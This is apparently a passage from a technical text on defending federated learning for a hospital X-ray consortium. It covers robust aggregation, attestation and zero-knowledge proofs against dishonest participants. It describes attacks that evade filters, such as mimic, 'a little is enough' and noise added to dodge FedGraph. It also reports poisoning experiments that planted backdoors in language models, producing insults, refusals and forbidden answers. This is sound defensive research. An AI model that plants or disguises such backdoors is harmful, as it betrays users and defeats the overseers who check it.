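- AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that might let the software managing the virtual machines interfere with a program inside one. AMD has released mitigations.
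- Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious host can read protected memory and forge attestations without opening the machine.

The hospitals can protect against the flaws that AMD has fixed by refusing attestations from machines without the latest firmware. To prevent the physical attacks, they need to keep the suspect away from the hardware. All five could rent attested machines in a data centre run by a company with no stake in the result. E would then need help from that company's staff to attack the hardware, but E's images would have to leave the hospital.

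If the hospitals share one machine, they should also record its chip's identity and accept attestations only from that chip. Otherwise E could extract the key from a server it owns, pass that server off as the shared machine and receive the other hospitals' X-rays.

If the machines stay in the hospitals, the consortium can combine attestation with occasional replay audits on a computer that E does not control. E can use a stolen key to sign a false update, but honestly replaying the training on the registered images would not reproduce that update.

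## Filtering suspicious updates by their statistics

Replay audits and attestation check how a hospital produced its update. In robust aggregation, the aggregator looks only at the numbers it receives and limits the effect of outliers. This requires little computation and no access to the images. Of the four claims about a contribution, it partly supports harmlessness but none of the others, because the filter cannot establish where the data came from or whether the hospital followed the agreed procedure.

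### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose the hospitals return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0 for one parameter, and the 9.0 comes from hospital E. With equal weights, the mean is 2.64, far from every honest value.

The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one, here 1.1. The *trimmed mean* removes the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $k = 1$ it averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which also gives 1.1. Neither result would change if E sent a value of nine million. Neither rule weights values by archive size, so E gains nothing by overstating its number of images. However, hospital A's 40,000 images count no more than E's 5,000.

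Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced Krum in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. They first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding partners can defeat that rule. Suppose three honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, one colluder sends 100, and the other sends 25.75, the mean of all five values. The mean always has the smallest total squared distance, so the aggregator picks 25.75.

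Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. With $n$ partners, of whom up to $f$ are dishonest, it gives update $g_i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $g_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the shared update. With five hospitals and $f = 1$, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The five values in the first example score 0.05, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 123.25. B and C tie, and Krum takes the one listed first, so the result is B's 1.0.

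Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires at least $2f + 3$ partners to tolerate $f$ dishonest ones. A group of five hospitals can therefore tolerate one dishonest partner, but tolerating two would require seven hospitals. The proof also assumes that honest updates differ only by chance.

Krum discards all but one update. A common variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates and usually works better in practice. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, with error bounds never worse than Krum's.

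### When the outlier is honest

Now suppose E is honest and sends 3.0 because it treats many patients with a rare lung disease. The mean of the five honest values is 1.44, but the median and trimmed mean are still 1.1, and Krum still picks 1.0, just as when E sent 9.0. The model may then fail to learn about the disease, even though the organisations trained together partly to learn from different kinds of patient.

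Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this effect without any attacker. They trained a network on handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and gave the 20 participants different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, while the median reached 80.4 per cent. The filtered models had largely learned only the two or three most common digits.

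*SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that most guarantees for these filters assume that honest updates cluster tightly, and gives hospital images as an example of data that vary by region. The consortium could therefore treat an outlier as a reason to investigate. If a replay audit reproduces E's update from its registered archive and patients' charts support the labels, the aggregator can include the update. These checks take time, but they are practical because five hospitals produce few updates.

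### A limit on every filter

No cleverer rule can fully solve this problem. Suppose the aggregator receives 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0 and knows that at most one hospital is dishonest. If all five are honest, the right answer is their mean, 1.44. If hospital E, which sent 3.0, is lying, the right answer is the mean of the other four, 1.05. The aggregator receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The best compromise between the two, 1.245, is wrong by 0.195 either way.

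Karimireddy and colleagues used this kind of argument to prove a lower bound on the error that more training steps cannot reduce. The bound has the same form as the earlier limit for poisoned data, $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$, where $\delta$ is the share of participants who are dishonest, $\zeta^2$ is the spread of the honest gradients and $\mu$ is the steepness of the error.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, gave a more detailed version of this bound, in which honest hospitals may disagree more while the model is still far from its best:

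$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest hospitals, $L_i(\theta)$ is the error of model $\theta$ on hospital $i$'s data, and $L_H$ is the average of these errors. $G^2$ limits the disagreement that remains at the best model, and $B$ describes how quickly disagreement grows with the average gradient. If $f$ of $n$ partners are dishonest, any error $\varepsilon$ that a method can guarantee must satisfy

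$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

$\varepsilon$ measures how far the honest hospitals' average error stays above the lowest possible value. The formula applies when $f/n$ is below $1/(2+B^2)$. At or above that share, no method can guarantee any limit on the error.

These are worst-case results for problems with a single best model, and filters often do better. Allouah and colleagues tested a regression task with three attackers and seven honest participants, each of whom held one data point. A trimmed mean still worked when the aggregator first averaged each update with its nearest neighbours.

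There is also an exception when one model can fit every honest partner's data, because $G$ is then zero. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this is typical of large neural networks and prove that training can then reach the best model if $B$ and the dishonest share are small enough. The honest updates grow more alike as training goes on, so an attack becomes easier to spot. A larger network would not remove the disagreement between hospitals whose radiologists label the same finding differently.

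The hospitals could also share less of the model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), participants jointly train the layers that extract features, but each keeps its own final layer. In tests on pictures, handwritten characters and exam scores, this worked better than training one common model, whether Krum or the trimmed mean was used. The hospitals would end up with five slightly different models, and a dishonest partner could still attack the shared layers.

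### Five hospitals or thousands of phones

One dishonest partner makes up a much larger share of a small group than of a large one. The table shows the results of Allouah and colleagues' formula for groups of different sizes.

| Participants | Dishonest | $f/(n-2f)$, the factor when $B = 0$ | No guarantee once $B^2$ reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hospitals | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 5 hospitals | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
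| 10 hospitals | 1 | 0.13 | 8 |
| 10,000 phones | 1 | 0.0001 | 9,998 |
| 10,000 phones | 2,000 | 0.33 | 3 |

An attacker would need to control 2,000 of 10,000 phones to have the same share of participants as one dishonest hospital in five. Unusual but honest participants are also easier to recognise in a large group. Among 10,000 phones, hundreds may belong to people with the same uncommon habits, so their updates resemble each other, while the only hospital that treats a rare disease may send updates unlike any others. However, an attacker can register fake phones much more easily than it can invent a hospital.

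Collusion does more damage than a second dishonest vote would by itself. Suppose three honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and two dishonest ones copy the 3.0. The honest mean is 1.63, but the median and Krum both give 3.0 because three of the five hospitals sent that value. Plain averaging gives 2.18, which is closer to the honest mean, so the filters make the result worse here. No filter could tell the copies from the honest update, because they are identical.

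Karimireddy and colleagues call this the mimic attack. They tested it with 25 participants, five of them dishonest, the same share as one hospital in five. The attackers could see the other participants' updates. Making participants commit to their updates before seeing the others' would prevent exact copying, though the attackers may still be able to estimate an honest update.

The researchers propose a remedy called bucketing, in which the aggregator groups the updates at random, averages each group and filters the averages. These averages are more alike than the original updates, so the filter is less likely to reject an unusual honest partner. The researchers also tested centred clipping, which starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each update can move the result from that guess. With a starting guess of 1.0 and a limit of 0.5, E still has some influence in the first example,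 but the result is 1.14 whether E sends 3.0 or 9.0.

| Rule | Accuracy with no attacker and some digits rare | The same, with bucketing | Accuracy under the mimic attack | The same, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

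Plain averaging did well here because copying an honest update does little harm to an average. Averaging still has no protection against extreme values.

Bucketing does not suit five hospitals. Groups of two leave only three averages, and Krum cannot tolerate any dishonest inputs when it has only three. Two dishonest hospitals have an 80 per cent chance of being in different groups and corrupting two of the three averages, in which case the median fails too. Centred clipping looks more useful, but its proof covers a dishonest share of at most a tenth, and one hospital in five is twice that. The hospitals would also have to choose the clipping limit without knowing how much honest updates should differ.

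### Comparing updates with trusted data

The aggregator can avoid relying on a majority if it has some trustworthy data. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives it a small, clean "root" dataset, which may have fewer than 100 examples.

1. The aggregator trains on the root dataset and obtains its own update $g_0$.
2. It gives each partner's update a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative:
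$$T_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$
3. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$, so a partner gains nothing by sending huge numbers.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

For example, take a model with two parameters and let $g_0 = (1, 0)$. An update of (2, 0) points the same way, so it scores 1 and shrinks to (1, 0). An update of (3, 4) scores 0.6 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). An update of (−5, 0) points the opposite way and scores 0. The weighted average is (0.85, 0.30).

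On one version of the handwritten-digit task, the trained model misclassified 4 per cent of test images even when 60 per cent of participants colluded in an attack designed against this rule. Plain averaging with no attackers gave the same error rate. By contrast, an attack designed against Krum raised the error rate of a model trained with it from 10 to 90 per cent.

The root dataset has to be clean and resemble the partners' combined data. If hospital A supplied it, the other hospitals' updates would be judged against A's patients. If all five contributed, E could poison its share. A small dataset may also leave out rare conditions. If 1 per cent of X-rays show a certain disease, a random set of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no cases, in which case a hospital that specialises in that disease might get a low trust score. The hospitals could ask an outside body to assemble the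 set and include rare conditions deliberately.

The specially designed attack tried to undo the model's progress rather than plant a backdoor. Cao and colleagues also tested a backdoor attack that enlarges its update, and they report that their method withstood it. But an update with a trust score of 0.9 can still have a component that points in an unrelated direction and is 44 per cent as long as the whole update. This leaves room for a subtler backdoor.

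### Updates that agree too closely

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look for updates that are too similar to each other. They argue that honest participants in language-model tuning have varied data and so send varied updates, while attackers planting the same backdoor send updates that move the model in the same direction.

The aggregator draws a graph with a point for each participant and joins two points if the cosine similarity between their updates exceeds 0.8. For each participant, it counts the direct links and calculates how often the participant lies on the shortest path between two others and how close it is to everyone else. A clustering program groups participants by these three numbers and discards those outside the largest group. The method assumes that most participants are honest.

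Chen and colleagues tested five backdoor attacks on three language models with about 7 billion parameters. Up to four of the ten participants were dishonest and poisoned half their own data. The table gives the range of success rates across models and attacks when the trigger was present.

| What the attacker wanted | With plain averaging | With FedGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting answers | 7–92% | 0–4% |
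| Refusals of ordinary requests | 21–91% | 0–18% |
| Answers to forbidden requests | 28–57% | 0–21% |
| Wrong classification of a sentence's sentiment | 51–76% | 29–50% |

The abstract's claim that success rates consistently fall below 10 per cent does not match these results. But the figures for sentiment probably exaggerate the remaining danger. After filtering, the models gave the attacker's answer 30 to 50 per cent of the time even without the trigger, so the trigger itself had little effect.

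In the insulting-answers test on Llama 2, FedGraph caught 95.5 per cent of malicious updates and discarded 2.3 per cent of honest ones. Two earlier filters, FLAME and FreqFed, caught 16 and 23 per cent and discarded about half of the honest updates.

These results are less encouraging for the X-ray consortium. When only one of the ten participants was dishonest, FedGraph caught just 30 to 40 per cent of its updates and discarded 8 to 14 per cent of honest ones. A lone attacker is probably harder to catch because it has no accomplice to resemble. With plain averaging, the backdoor in that test was also weak, succeeding about 10 per cent of the time on average. But one dishonest hospital in five would be twice as large a share of the participants, so its backdoor might succeed more often. With three attackers, one type of backdoor succeeded 34 per cent of the time with the filter and 31 per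 cent without it.

The participants' data in these tests may also differ less than hospitals' data would. Chen and colleagues varied the length of each participant's texts, rather than their subject or source. When they made the lengths differ as much as possible between participants, the filter's detection rate fell to 85 per cent on average, and to 56 per cent for one attack.

Chen and colleagues report no result for ordinary training without an attack, so it is unclear how much the filter reduces accuracy. The filtered model had a perplexity of 353, compared with more than 255,000 for plain averaging, but 353 is still poor for a model of this size. Adding heavy random noise to the updates stopped every backdoor in one set of tests, but the model then wrote nonsense.

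### Attackers who stay inside the honest spread

A dishonest partner who knows the filter can send values that the filter will accept. Karimireddy and colleagues tested one such attack, called "a little is enough". The attacker estimates the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values and sends $m - z\sigma$ for some small number $z$. If hospitals A to D send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.11. With $z = 1$, E sends 0.94.

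That value lies between two honest ones, so it doesn't look suspicious. The median of all five is now 1.0 and the trimmed mean is 1.01, both below the honest mean of 1.05. The shift is small, but E can repeat it in every round and for every parameter. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the bias can build up until training fails. When hospitals have very different patients, $\sigma$ is larger, so the attacker can shift the result further without standing out.

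Cao and colleagues describe a more general method by Fang and others, which needs only the aggregation rule and an estimate of the honest updates. The attacker simulates the filter and searches for the updates that move its result furthest in the wrong direction:

$$\max_{g'_1,\ldots,g'_f}\; s^{\top}(g - g')$$

$g$ is the result without an attack, $g'$ is the result with the malicious updates $g'_1$ to $g'_f$, and $s$ records whether each parameter in $g$ would have gone up or down. This method produced the attack that raised Krum's error to 90 per cent. It works best if the attacker sees everyone's updates, but the attacker can also estimate them from their own data, so keeping updates secret makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

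As a defence, each hospital can send a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging reduces the random variation that can hide an attack, and it made training more stable in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests. But it does not remove lasting differences between hospitals.

Chen and colleagues argue that attackers who try to evade FedGraph must weaken their attack. Fewer attackers or less poisoned data made the backdoor less effective, and doubling the size of the malicious updates made the model repeat meaningless text. However, they did not test an attack built to evade their filter. Two colluders could each add different random noise to the same malicious update. If the noise were as large as the update, the cosine between their updates would fall from 1 to about 0.5, below the threshold of 0.8. The malicious updates might then blend in if the honest updates also differed widely.

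An update that carries a backdoor may look normal without being disguised. If E trains correctly on an archive with 250 relabelled X-rays, the other 95 per cent of its images still move the model as honest data would. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, poisoned updates looked normal late in training. Karimireddy and colleagues measured only overall accuracy and described backdoors as an open problem.

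### What the aggregator must do honestly

All these filters require an honest aggregator that can see each update. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server, and Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control it. In the X-ray consortium, the contractor could drop hospital D's update and claim that the filter had rejected it. The hospitals receive only the new shared model, so they could not tell whether this was true. Running the filter in attested hardware would let them check.

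These filters also cannot run under secure aggregation, because it hides the individual updates. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having each participant calculate its own FLTrust score and prove in zero knowledge that the score is correct for its encrypted update.

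## Checking properties of data and updates that stay hidden

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) explain in *RoFL* that running a filter such as the median on updates hidden by secure aggregation would require general-purpose multi-party computation among all participants, which is too resource-intensive for large groups. Checking each update separately takes fewer resources, because each hospital can prove that its own update satisfies a rule. The rule is usually a limit on the update's length.

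### What a length limit achieves

Here an update $u$ is the change that a hospital makes to the shared model, and its length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The hospitals agree on a limit $C$, and an honest hospital shrinks any update that exceeds it. If all five have equal weight, hospital E contributes at most

$$\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{5}\, u_E \right\rVert \le \frac{C}{5}$$

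to the average. In the round worked through earlier, a parameter started at 0.50 and E returned −7.82 to drag the average down, which is a change of −8.32. With a limit of 0.1 on that parameter, E could move the average by at most 0.02. If its honest update would have been +0.1 and it sends −0.1 instead, the average ends up 0.04 too low.

Over 100 rounds, E's small pushes could add up to a total movement of $20C$, which is 2.0 in this example. The honest hospitals' next updates will usually undo part of the damage, because E's changes raise the model's error on their images. But if none of them has X-rays with a metal marker, a backdoor that depends on the marker won't cause errors on their images for training to correct.

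Lycklama and colleagues found this difference in experiments on handwritten digits and small colour pictures, with 30 or 40 participants in each round. Without a limit, one dishonest participant planted a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits and 100 for the pictures. Limits of 4 and 5 stopped this attack and three others by attackers who knew the limit. One attacker kept its update within the limit throughout training, another changed parameters that honest participants rarely touch, and the third simulated later rounds to find an update that would last.

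An attacker who took part in every round could keep the backdoor working more than 95 per cent of the time for the digits and 80 per cent for the pictures. Limits of 1 and 5 prevented this with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy. These backdoors targeted common inputs, such as green cars. Limits were much less effective against backdoors that targeted rare inputs, such as a 7 written in the European style. A model has to memorise rare examples to handle them well, and honest participants seldom have examples that would correct a false one.

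In these tests, a single attacker made up about 3 per cent of the participants in each round, whereas one hospital in a group of five makes up 20 per cent. The hospitals would probably need a tighter limit, which would also shrink more of the honest updates and could slow training.

### Proving the length of a hidden update

Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, use a theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. A participant rounds its update $x$ to whole numbers, commits to it and finds four more whole numbers such that

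$$C^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2$$

It then proves in zero knowledge that this equation holds for the committed numbers. Suppose the limit is 5 and the update is (2, 3, −1). The squares add up to 14, which is 11 less than 5² = 25, and 11 = 9 + 1 + 1 + 0. If the update were (4, 3, 2), the squares would add up to 29 and the remainder would be −4, which is not a sum of squares.

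However, the proof works with remainders after division by a large prime, which creates a loophole. If the prime were 101, −4 would be the same as 97, which is 81 + 16. The dishonest participant could then use 9, 4, 0 and 0, and the total of 126 would leave the required remainder of 25.

To close the loophole, the participant also proves that each number is too small for the total to exceed the prime. In this example, a limit of 3 on each of the seven numbers would keep the total at or below 63, so it could not reach 126. The honest proof above would still pass. Ma and colleagues use a 253-bit prime, which allows honest values to be much larger.

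As with other commitments, the participant also has to prove that the committed update is the one it sent for aggregation.

### RoFL and Armadillo compared

RoFL adds length checks to an existing form of secure aggregation that uses cancelling masks. Participants make commitments that can be added together, and prove that the committed numbers lie within the agreed range. Armadillo replaces the masks with encryption that also allows addition:

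$$y_i = A s_i + e_i + \Delta x_i$$

Each participant encrypts its update $x_i$ as $As_i + e_i + \Delta x_i$, where $A$ is a public matrix, $s_i$ a fresh secret key, $e_i$ a little random noise and $\Delta$ a large scaling number. Adding two encrypted updates gives an encryption of their sum, which can be decrypted with the sum of the keys. For example, suppose each update is a single number and $\Delta = 100$. Hospital A encrypts 3 as 37 + 2 + 300 = 339, where 37 comes from its key and 2 is noise. Hospital B encrypts 4 as 52 − 1 + 400 = 451. The total is 790. Subtracting the keys' contribution of 89 leaves 701. Rounding to the nearest 100 removes the noise, and dividing the resulting 700 by 100 gives 7, the sum of the two updates.

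One round of Armadillo runs as follows.

1. Each participant sends its encrypted update to the server and splits its key into shares for a committee of other participants. It proves that the encryption and the shares are correct and that the update is within the limits.
2. The server removes anyone whose proof fails. Committee members check their shares and can complain about a bad one, with evidence that the server can verify.
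3. The server removes anyone with a valid complaint against them and tells the committee who remains. Each member adds up the remaining participants' shares, and from these sums the server recovers the total key and decrypts the total update.

The complaints must include evidence because otherwise a dishonest committee member could get an honest participant removed. The server can also correct a limited number of false sums from the committee.

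The comparison below relies partly on Ma and colleagues' analysis of the older system. In the formulas, $\ell$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of participants and $k$ the committee size. The formulas show how overhead grows with these quantities but don't give running times.

| | RoFL | Armadillo |
|---|---|---|
| What a participant proves | The update is within limits on its length or on each number | The same, plus correct encryption and correct key shares |
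| If someone cheats | The server has to abort the round | The server removes the cheat and continues |
| Exchanges with the server per round | 6 | 3 |
| Participant's computing | $\ell \log n$ | $\ell + k$ for most; $n + k$ for the committee's work |
| Participant's traffic | $\ell + \log n$ | $\ell + k$ for most; $n + k$ for the committee's work |
| Server's computing | $\ell n$ | $\ell n + kn$ |
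| Server's traffic | $\ell n + n \log n$ | $\ell n + kn$ |
| Trust in the server for privacy | Claims to protect against a malicious server | The server must follow the protocol, though it may try to learn from what it sees |

Ma and colleagues say that RoFL gives no formal proof of its stronger privacy claim, and that a common proof technique fails when participants must also prove facts about their updates. They acknowledge that a malicious server could exploit Armadillo's complaints to learn an honest participant's key share.

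Armadillo was tested on a laptop-class processor, with one thread for each participant. With about 1,000 parameters, the proofs took about 1 second and the participant sent 166 kilobytes. With about 16,000 parameters, the proofs took 15 seconds, about 8 of them for proving the limits on the update itself, and the participant sent 660 kilobytes. The server, using eight threads, needed 3 to 15 milliseconds more for each additional participant.

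Ma and colleagues compared Armadillo with ACORN-robust, an earlier protocol that can also continue after removing a cheat. Armadillo needs about 1.6 times as much computing from each participant, but only 3 exchanges instead of 9 to 13. Having fewer exchanges matters for phones, because the server has to wait for slow or disconnected ones each time, but it matters less for five hospitals with reliable servers. ACORN-robust's developers never implemented it, so the figures for its participants are estimates based on counting operations.

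An X-ray network with 10 million parameters is about 600 times as large as the largest model in these tests. If proving time and upload size grew in proportion to model size, the proofs would take about two and a half hours on one thread, and each hospital would upload 320 megabytes instead of 40. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and consider very large ones out of scope. They also round every number in an update to a whole number from −6 to 6, so the hospitals would need to check whether such coarse rounding reduces accuracy.

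The committee is also too large for five hospitals to form. The tests assume 512 members because each participant packs a key of 256 numbers into one set of shares. Under the paper's conditions, the hospitals could instead share each number separately and correct one dishonest hospital's false shares, but only if no hospital dropped out.

Another system, EIFFeL, lets the participants choose the rule that hidden updates must satisfy. Ma and colleagues reject it for phones because each participant's work grows with the square of the number of participants. That square is a million for 1,000 phones but only 25 for five hospitals, so EIFFeL may suit a small consortium.

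### Testing an update on other hospitals' images

An update can stay within a length limit without improving the model. SLVR, a system from 2025, uses multi-party computation to test hidden updates on the participants' private data. Each hospital could split its update and a small set of test images into secret shares. The computers that hold the shares would run each updated model on the other hospitals' images and reveal only whether the model passed.

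Suppose hospital A's update scores 91, 90 and 88 per cent on test images from hospitals B, C and D. Hospital E wants the update rejected, so it supplies images with false labels, on which the update scores 12 per cent. The average score is 70 per cent, but the median is 89, so A's update would still pass a rule based on the median. Two colluding hospitals could pull the median down much further, because they would supply half of the four scores.

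This kind of test can detect even a short update that makes the model worse at ordinary cases. Like other accuracy tests, it will usually miss a backdoor. It can also penalise an honest specialist hospital, whose update may slightly lower accuracy on the other hospitals' images. The hospitals could include some of the specialist's images in the test, but the specialist would then be helping to judge its own update.

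### Testing a hidden dataset

The hospitals could also test the data before training starts. Suppose they expect collapsed lungs in 6 per cent of X-rays, so E's archive of 5,000 should contain about 300. If E relabels 250 of them as healthy, only 50 remain. A chi-squared test, which measures the gap between observed and expected counts, gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(50-300)^2}{300} + \frac{(4950-4700)^2}{4700} \approx 222$$

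Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. E can prove in zero knowledge that it calculated the value correctly from the labels it committed to, without showing anyone else an individual record.

HOLMES, presented in 2023, applies this idea to organisations that train inside multi-party computation. Running the test there would be slow, so each organisation calculates the statistics on its own data and proves in zero knowledge that they are correct. A consistency check then ensures that the same data is used in training.

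The threshold needs care, because even small differences look significant in large archives. If 6.5 per cent of hospital A's 40,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, the value is about 18, so A fails the test over half a percentage point. Hospitals treat different patients, so it would make more sense for them to agree on an acceptable range, such as 3 to 10 per cent. E could still pass by relabelling 250 healthy X-rays as collapsed lungs to restore the total, but this would double the number of false labels and make them easier to find by checking patients' charts.

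Duddu and colleagues proposed a related method, property attestation, in 2023. It lets a company that trains a model show a customer or regulator that its training data has a required property, such as a certain proportion of women, without revealing the data. One way is to infer the property from the finished model, which takes little computation but can give wrong answers. A cryptographic proof is more reliable but needs more computation, so they suggest combining the two. The X-ray consortium could use property attestation to show a regulator that its patients include enough people of each sex and age group, provided the hospitals recorded these details truthfully.

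### Rules about loss, forgetting and personalisation

*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) provides a general framework for proving that participants followed policies, which are rules agreed in advance. A policy can refer to a participant's private data, private model or actions in earlier rounds. The participant commits to these and proves that they satisfy the policy. George and colleagues tested four versions, using a consortium of hospitals as an example. The updates are public in three versions and hidden in the fourth.

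The first policy requires the hospital's model to do well enough on the hospital's own data:

$$L(w_t + u_i;\, D_i) \le \tau, \qquad n_i = |D_i|$$

$L$ is the model's loss (its error) on the committed dataset $D_i$, $w_t$ is the shared model, $u_i$ is the update, and $\tau$ is the highest loss the hospitals will accept. The second condition ties the hospital's weight to the number of examples it committed to, so E could no longer claim 45,000 images after registering 5,000.

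The policy does not check how the hospital trained, so the proof is much smaller than a full proof of training. But the proof does not show that the update was computed correctly. Hospital B could skip four of its five passes over the data and still satisfy the policy if its loss was low enough.

The second policy applies when the hospitals teach the model a new task, such as recognising another disease, and don't want it to forget the old ones. It limits a weighted sum of the changes to the hospital's previous model:

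$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(w_j - w_j^{\text{ref}})^2 \le \tau$$

Here, $w_j$ is a parameter of the hospital's new model, and $w_j^{\text{ref}}$ is the same parameter in its last accepted model. The importance value $F_j$ is an estimate of how strongly the earlier predictions depended on that parameter, and $\lambda$ is a constant that the hospitals choose. Suppose $\lambda = 2$, one parameter has an importance of 10 and changes by 0.2, and another has an importance of 0.1 and changes by 2. Each change adds 0.4 to the total. Under an ordinary length limit, the second change would count as ten times as large. The hospital keeps its old model and the importance values private, but it cannot replace them because it committed to them earlier.

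The third policy is for hospitals that each adapt the model to their own patients. A hospital proves that its private model comes close to minimising an agreed objective, which combines the error on its own data with a penalty for moving away from the shared model. It also proves that it computed its public update from that private model using the agreed formula. The proof does not cover how accurate the private model is.

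In the fourth version, each hospital encrypts its update and proves that the update's length is within a limit. Three aggregators must cooperate to decrypt the total. No single aggregator sees an individual update, but all three together could decrypt one. The prototype also relies on a trusted party to create the keys.

George and colleagues timed the proofs on a cloud server with 32 virtual processors, for five participants over five rounds.

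| Policy | Time for one participant's proof | Aggregator's time | Time to check all five participants | Data sent by each participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 80 seconds | 121 seconds | 9 seconds | 0.1 MB |
| Forgetting | 542 seconds | 569 seconds | 28 seconds | 2.3 MB |
| Personalisation | 640 seconds | 524 seconds | 28 seconds | 2.3 MB |
| Length limit on an encrypted update | 2.5 seconds | 31 seconds | 7 seconds, including the aggregation | 0.6 MB |

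The times in the last row are for a different kind of proof, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Checking a single proof from any of the first three versions takes less than 4 seconds.

The first two proofs covered only four images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the third covered only two. If hospital E had to make a proof of the same size for every four of its 5,000 images, the loss policy would take about 28 hours per round, and hospital A would need more than nine days. X-rays and the networks that read them are also much larger, so the hospitals would probably have to prove the loss on a small random sample, drawn after each hospital had committed to its archive and its update.

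### What the rules did for learning

In separate experiments, George and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 100 participants for 100 rounds. In two rounds, 20 per cent of participants sent a model that always answered "0". The researchers compared training that rejected updates that broke the policy with training that accepted every update. They applied the policies directly, without generating proofs.

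| What they measured | Policy enforced | Everything accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the shared model under the loss policy | 49.4% | 33.1% |
| Forgetting after the second, third and fourth tasks, in percentage points | 0, 1 and 2.5 | 12, 5 and 3.5 |
| Accuracy on the newest task after the fourth task | 21.4% | 28.5% |
| Average accuracy of the personalised models | 90.5% | 83.7% |
| Accuracy of the shared model in the personalised version | 36.9% | 55.7% |

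Each policy improved what it was meant to protect, but limiting forgetting made it harder to learn the newest task, and the personalisation policy left the shared model much less accurate. George and colleagues expected the drop in accuracy, since they were aiming for good personalised models, but a consortium that wants one common X-ray model would see it as a serious loss.

A model that always answers "0" is easy to reject because it does badly on almost any dataset. The results give no evidence about backdoors, and the loss policy may even favour a backdoored model. If E's committed archive contains 250 falsely labelled X-rays, a model that has learned the false labels will have a lower loss on it than one that has not. The researchers chose the thresholds by repeated experiments and did not compare the policies with filters such as the median. The first model's accuracy was low for this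 task, where plain averaging can exceed 98 per cent. Each participant used only six new images per round, so the gap between the two columns is more informative than the percentages.

George and colleagues state that a proof applies to the data a participant committed to and does not show that this data is genuine or representative. They suggest that participants register their datasets when they join, so that later proofs refer to the same data. E could still register nine copies of each image. It would then have 45,000 committed records and a valid proof of its dataset's size. The hospitals would need a separate proof that no image appears twice, and even that would miss copies with small changes.

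### Proving that the aggregator followed the rule

The aggregator can prove in the same way that it did its own work correctly. In zkFL, a system by Wang and colleagues, participants commit to their updates and the aggregator proves in zero knowledge that it calculated the total from the committed values. This protects the hospitals from a contractor that changes the total, but George and colleagues note that zkFL does not check the participants' updates.

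For a plain sum, the hospitals could instead multiply their Pedersen commitments and check that the announced total opens the product, as described earlier. A zero-knowledge proof can also cover the weights and the calculation of the next model. In PoCoFL, the aggregator publishes a record of the updates it accepted, together with the participants' proofs. It then proves three things:

1. It used every update in the record exactly once.
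2. It gave each update the agreed weight.
3. It calculated the new model from the result by the agreed rule.

In the earlier example round, the correct new value of the parameter was 0.521. If the contractor announced 0.530 for the same record, it could not produce a valid proof. Anyone who holds the record can repeat the checks later without seeing the images.

The contractor could still leave hospital D out of the record. It could then prove that the weighted average of the other four hospitals' values, about 0.526, is correct for a record with four updates. George and colleagues say that their proof does not show that every submitted update entered the record. They also exclude collusion between a dishonest participant and the aggregator.

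Five hospitals can prevent the contractor from silently omitting an update by requiring all five updates in every round. PoCoFL's personalisation version has a similar rule, which requires the record to contain exactly the participants chosen for that round. The contractor could then no longer drop D and continue, but either the contractor or D could stop the training. If D's update were missing, the contractor could claim that D never sent it, and D could claim that the contractor discarded it. The proof cannot show which claim is true, so the hospitals would also need a record of submissions that the contractor does not control.

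## Audit logs and tracing the source of a fault

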